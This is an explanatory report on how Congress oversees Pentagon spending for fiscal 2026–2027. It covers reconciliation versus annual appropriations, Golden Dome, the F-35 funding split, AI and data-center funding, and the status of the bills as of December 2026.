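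Congress passed the reconciliation bill in July 2025. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, so the minority party cannot filibuster it. The law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion, equal to almost a fifth of the House's annual defense bill. House appropriators had written in June that the mandatory proposals were outside their jurisdiction, so the subcommittee was monitoring money whose terms it had not set.

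In the final joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees added a "Mandatory" column to the project tables. It shows reconciliation money that the Pentagon had received for the year and assigned to a specific budget line in the first part of its spend plan. Amounts in brackets are money that appropriators expected the Pentagon to use for a line but had not yet seen in a plan at that level of detail.

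A bracketed figure is therefore closer to a forecast. In a made-up example, the Navy has $40 million in the annual bill for unmanned boats with AI navigation software and expects another $100 million from reconciliation. The $100 million appears in the new column without brackets if the Pentagon has assigned it to that line, and in brackets if the Pentagon has not yet told Congress. If it is in brackets, the Navy might later receive more, less or nothing. Either way, the table would not show how the $140 million was split between the software and the boats.

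The new column showed both kinds of money side by side, which also made it clear how poorly they matched. The Pentagon identified $26.6 billion in shortfalls caused by mismatches between its fiscal 2026 request and the reconciliation law. Appropriators could not cover most of these shortfalls because they had only $8.4 billion more than the President's request, and the Pentagon also wanted money for other priorities.

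The House and Senate subcommittees' most detailed order on reconciliation money was about Golden Dome, the missile shield that had received $23 billion from the reconciliation law. They wrote that they could not properly assess it because the Pentagon had decided not to provide complete budget details. They gave the defense secretary 60 days from the appropriations act's passage, until April 4, 2026, to send a spend plan. The plan had to cover three fiscal years by budget line, describe and justify each program, and separate annual from mandatory money. A plan in the same format would also be useful for AI spending.

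McCollum told the House committee in June 2026 that the Pentagon had taken ten months to explain how it would spend the reconciliation money, and that she had "no confidence" it would do better next time. Her remarks appear in The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending—and the Future of Trump's Battleship*.

Accounts of how quickly the Pentagon used the money seem to conflict. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Warn Pentagon Reconciliation Plan Could Undermine Oversight* says the Pentagon used money meant for ten years in a single year. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that almost a year after the law passed, only 50 percent had been obligated, or legally committed to contracts and other expenses. Both could be right if the Pentagon planned to use the full amount in fiscal 2026 but signed contracts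 more slowly than planned.

### The fiscal 2027 request

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for another $350 billion through reconciliation, more than twice the previous amount. Its annual request was $1.15 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The subcommittee's bill covered about $1.07 trillion of that, since other bills fund items such as military construction.

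The request reportedly included $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of data centers and computing power. That would be more than 16 times the $1.8 billion AI total that the Pentagon published for fiscal 2025. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon never published a list of the programs included in the 2025 total. Some of the growth could also come from counting computing infrastructure that earlier totals left out.

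The AI Arsenal is not among the programs listed in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), the majority's announcement of its bill. The announcement does list three sums for related technology:

- $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on autonomous systems
- $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against small drones
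- more than $1.7 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and a program that speeds up the purchase of new technology.

Adding these amounts together would not produce an AI total, because defenses against drones can rely on jammers or guns as well as AI, and the innovation money can pay for technology unrelated to AI. The announcement also credits the bill with advancing President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security, but gives no dollar figure for that.

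### One program in two bills

Splitting the request made it harder to tell what even a familiar program would cost. The F-35 figures come from The Cipher Brief, and the Golden Dome figures come from a bill summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

| Program | Annual request | Reconciliation request |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 purchases | $7 billion for 32 aircraft | $10 billion for 53 aircraft |
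| F-35 modernization | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Golden Dome fund | $398 million | $17.1 billion |

The House committee examined the F-35 split and found that the annual request would buy only six aircraft, not 32. The White House budget office had assumed savings from a multi-year contract without sending Congress the necessary proposal, and had subtracted all of those savings from the annual side. It had also put the full cost of some parts, such as radars, on one side or the other, so neither side matched the price of the aircraft it was supposed to buy.

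Committee members could catch this because F-35s have a known price and can be counted. AI software has no comparable unit with a known price. If the Pentagon paid for an AI upgrade partly through annual F-35 modernization money and partly through reconciliation, an official could report either share as the full cost, and members would have little to check that figure against.

The House committee considered only the annual part of the fiscal 2027 request. Members wrote that they would work with the Pentagon on fiscal 2028 justification books that show a program's full funding, whichever law provides it. This would help mainly with AI programs that already have their own budget lines.

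### The case for reconciliation and the appropriators' answer

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink defended the request at a subcommittee hearing. He said the department considered all the money essential, however Congress provided it, and that a cut to either part would have "significant consequences." He did not say whether there was a backup plan if the reconciliation bill failed, though other defense officials had previously said they were prepared to change their approach. Reconciliation is attractive to the Pentagon because the money needs only a simple majority in the Senate, can remain available for years, and avoids many of the conditions that appropriators attach to their own bills.

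Calvert objected that mandatory funding bypasses the annual process Congress uses to oversee spending. He wanted the Air Force to move its most important programs into the annual request, including $7.7 billion for detecting moving targets in the air and $3.9 billion for a space data network. If these programs were as important as the Pentagon believed, he argued, they deserved the "full scrutiny and sustained attention" of appropriators. New York Democrat Joseph Morelle called the approach a "dangerous precedent" and asked whether it would continue. Meink said he could not speak to future budgets.

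Senate appropriators also questioned whether reconciliation gave the Pentagon useful flexibility. The administration wanted to use $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts, a plan the Senate Appropriations Committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms." Companies need to expect several years of orders before they build new factories. The committee also noted that a stopgap law extends annual funding but not programs funded through reconciliation.

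After almost a year, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the reconciliation money, even though it had more freedom over how to use it. This is the appropriators' best evidence against the idea that reconciliation delivers weapons faster. It isn't conclusive, because contracts for new programs can take longer to sign than those for established ones, and the reconciliation law may have paid for more new programs than an ordinary annual bill.

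Members of both parties made these complaints but disagreed about the remedy. Republicans had called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major defense purchases through a separate reconciliation bill, MeriTalk reported. Democrats on the House committee proposed applying the usual restrictions in appropriations bills to reconciliation money, according to a statement on their website. The Republican majority rejected a series of Democratic amendments, including one, probably this proposal, that it said had "inappropriately merged separate legislative processes."

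### Data centers and other AI provisions

The House committee added language to its bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The committee then approved the bill 34 to 27 along party lines on June 24, 2026.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, urged Congress to move away from possible restrictions on data centers and the use of AI, arguing that they would limit modernization and innovation. The Pentagon was also concerned that limits on technology and materials from China, Russia and Iran would strain its supply chain and discourage companies from working with the military. This account comes from the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

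Scrutiny of data centers could help Congress track AI costs, even if members want it for other reasons. A data center has a location, a construction schedule and an electricity bill, so it is easier to identify than a few thousand lines of software in an aircraft. Its cost could still be spread across several accounts. The building might fall under military construction, which a different subcommittee handles, while the money for computers comes from procurement accounts and the money for electricity from operation and maintenance. If a private company built the data center on leased military land, the construction cost might not appear in the Pentagon's budget.

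The Republican majority also rejected an amendment that it said would have "stifled AI innovation." The majority did not explain in the announcement what the amendment would have required, so the quotation shows only how opponents saw it.

Two other parts of the bill affect oversight but are not specifically about AI. The subcommittee's draft, the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would bar the Pentagon from merging the offices that deal with appropriators into its general congressional relations offices, and from interfering with an office's ability to answer the two Appropriations Committees. Staff in the offices that deal with appropriators are among those whom committee staff would ask about the AI share of a budget line.

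The bill also includes $250 million to speed up the move to modern financial systems that auditors can check. These could show more reliably who received a payment and which account it came from, but they would show whether the payment was for AI only if someone recorded that at the time.

### A $1 billion cut based on AI savings

House Appropriations Committee Democrats objected that the bill would let Defense Secretary Hegseth choose $1 billion in cuts from across the department without consulting Congress. They wrote that the cut rests on a "false assumption" of savings from AI tools.

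The majority's announcement did not mention the cut, but House appropriators had used similar reasoning for the civilian workforce cut they recommended in 2023. If software lets an office do the same work in fewer hours, the office should need less money. Reducing its budget in advance also prevents managers from spending the savings on something else. The $1 billion cut is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the House bill, so a department that uses AI widely could plausibly save that much.

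The cut would take effect whether or not the savings appeared. Suppose AI tools reduced the Pentagon's labor costs by $1 billion a year but cost $400 million to buy and run. The net saving would be $600 million, and officials would have to cut the other $400 million from something else. They might cut a wasteful contract, or they might delay maintenance and report that as an AI saving.

Testing the assumption would require knowing what the tools cost and what the work cost before and after the Pentagon introduced them. The Pentagon has had difficulty supplying the cost of the tools since 2021. A forecast like the one the House committee requested in 2023, checked later against actual staffing costs, would give members a much better basis for a cut of this kind.

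### How the Senate bill differs

The Senate committee's bill provides almost the same total as the President's annual request but divides it differently. It moves into the annual bill nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted to fund through reconciliation, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The committee also put $40.6 billion for the multi-year munitions contracts into the annual bill. Because the total barely changed, the committee must have given other programs less than the administration requested.

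Moving programs into the annual bill is a more direct answer than the House committee's plan for better documents in fiscal 2028, because the usual controls on budget lines then apply to them. Those controls would cover any AI program that senators moved, but programs left in the $350 billion request would still depend on a reconciliation bill.

Senate appropriators also acknowledged a "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration sent details of its fiscal 2027 request, but they were still dissatisfied and added several new budget and reporting requirements. The administration had asked for authority to sign the multi-year contracts only in a correction to the budget, months after the official request.

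### The bill and the reconciliation request in December 2026

The House committee's bill went onto the calendar for a floor vote on June 26, according to LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). McDougall reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) that by August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defense budget had drafted their versions, and none had addressed the $350 billion. Lawmakers were discussing a smaller package.

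Trump had urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion immediately. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican chair of the Senate defense appropriations subcommittee, thought it "safe to conclude" that there would be no such bill, according to Defense Daily.

Congress instead passed a stopgap law that froze spending levels through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). According to *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026), both the annual bill and the reconciliation request were still pending on October 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its fiscal 2027 bills on November 16, which left negotiators less than four weeks before the stopgap expired.

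As of December 5, there was no public sign that Congress had passed a full-year defense bill or approved the $350 billion. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. An AI project that the Pentagon requested only through reconciliation would have to wait for that separate law, unless appropriators funded it in the annual bill.
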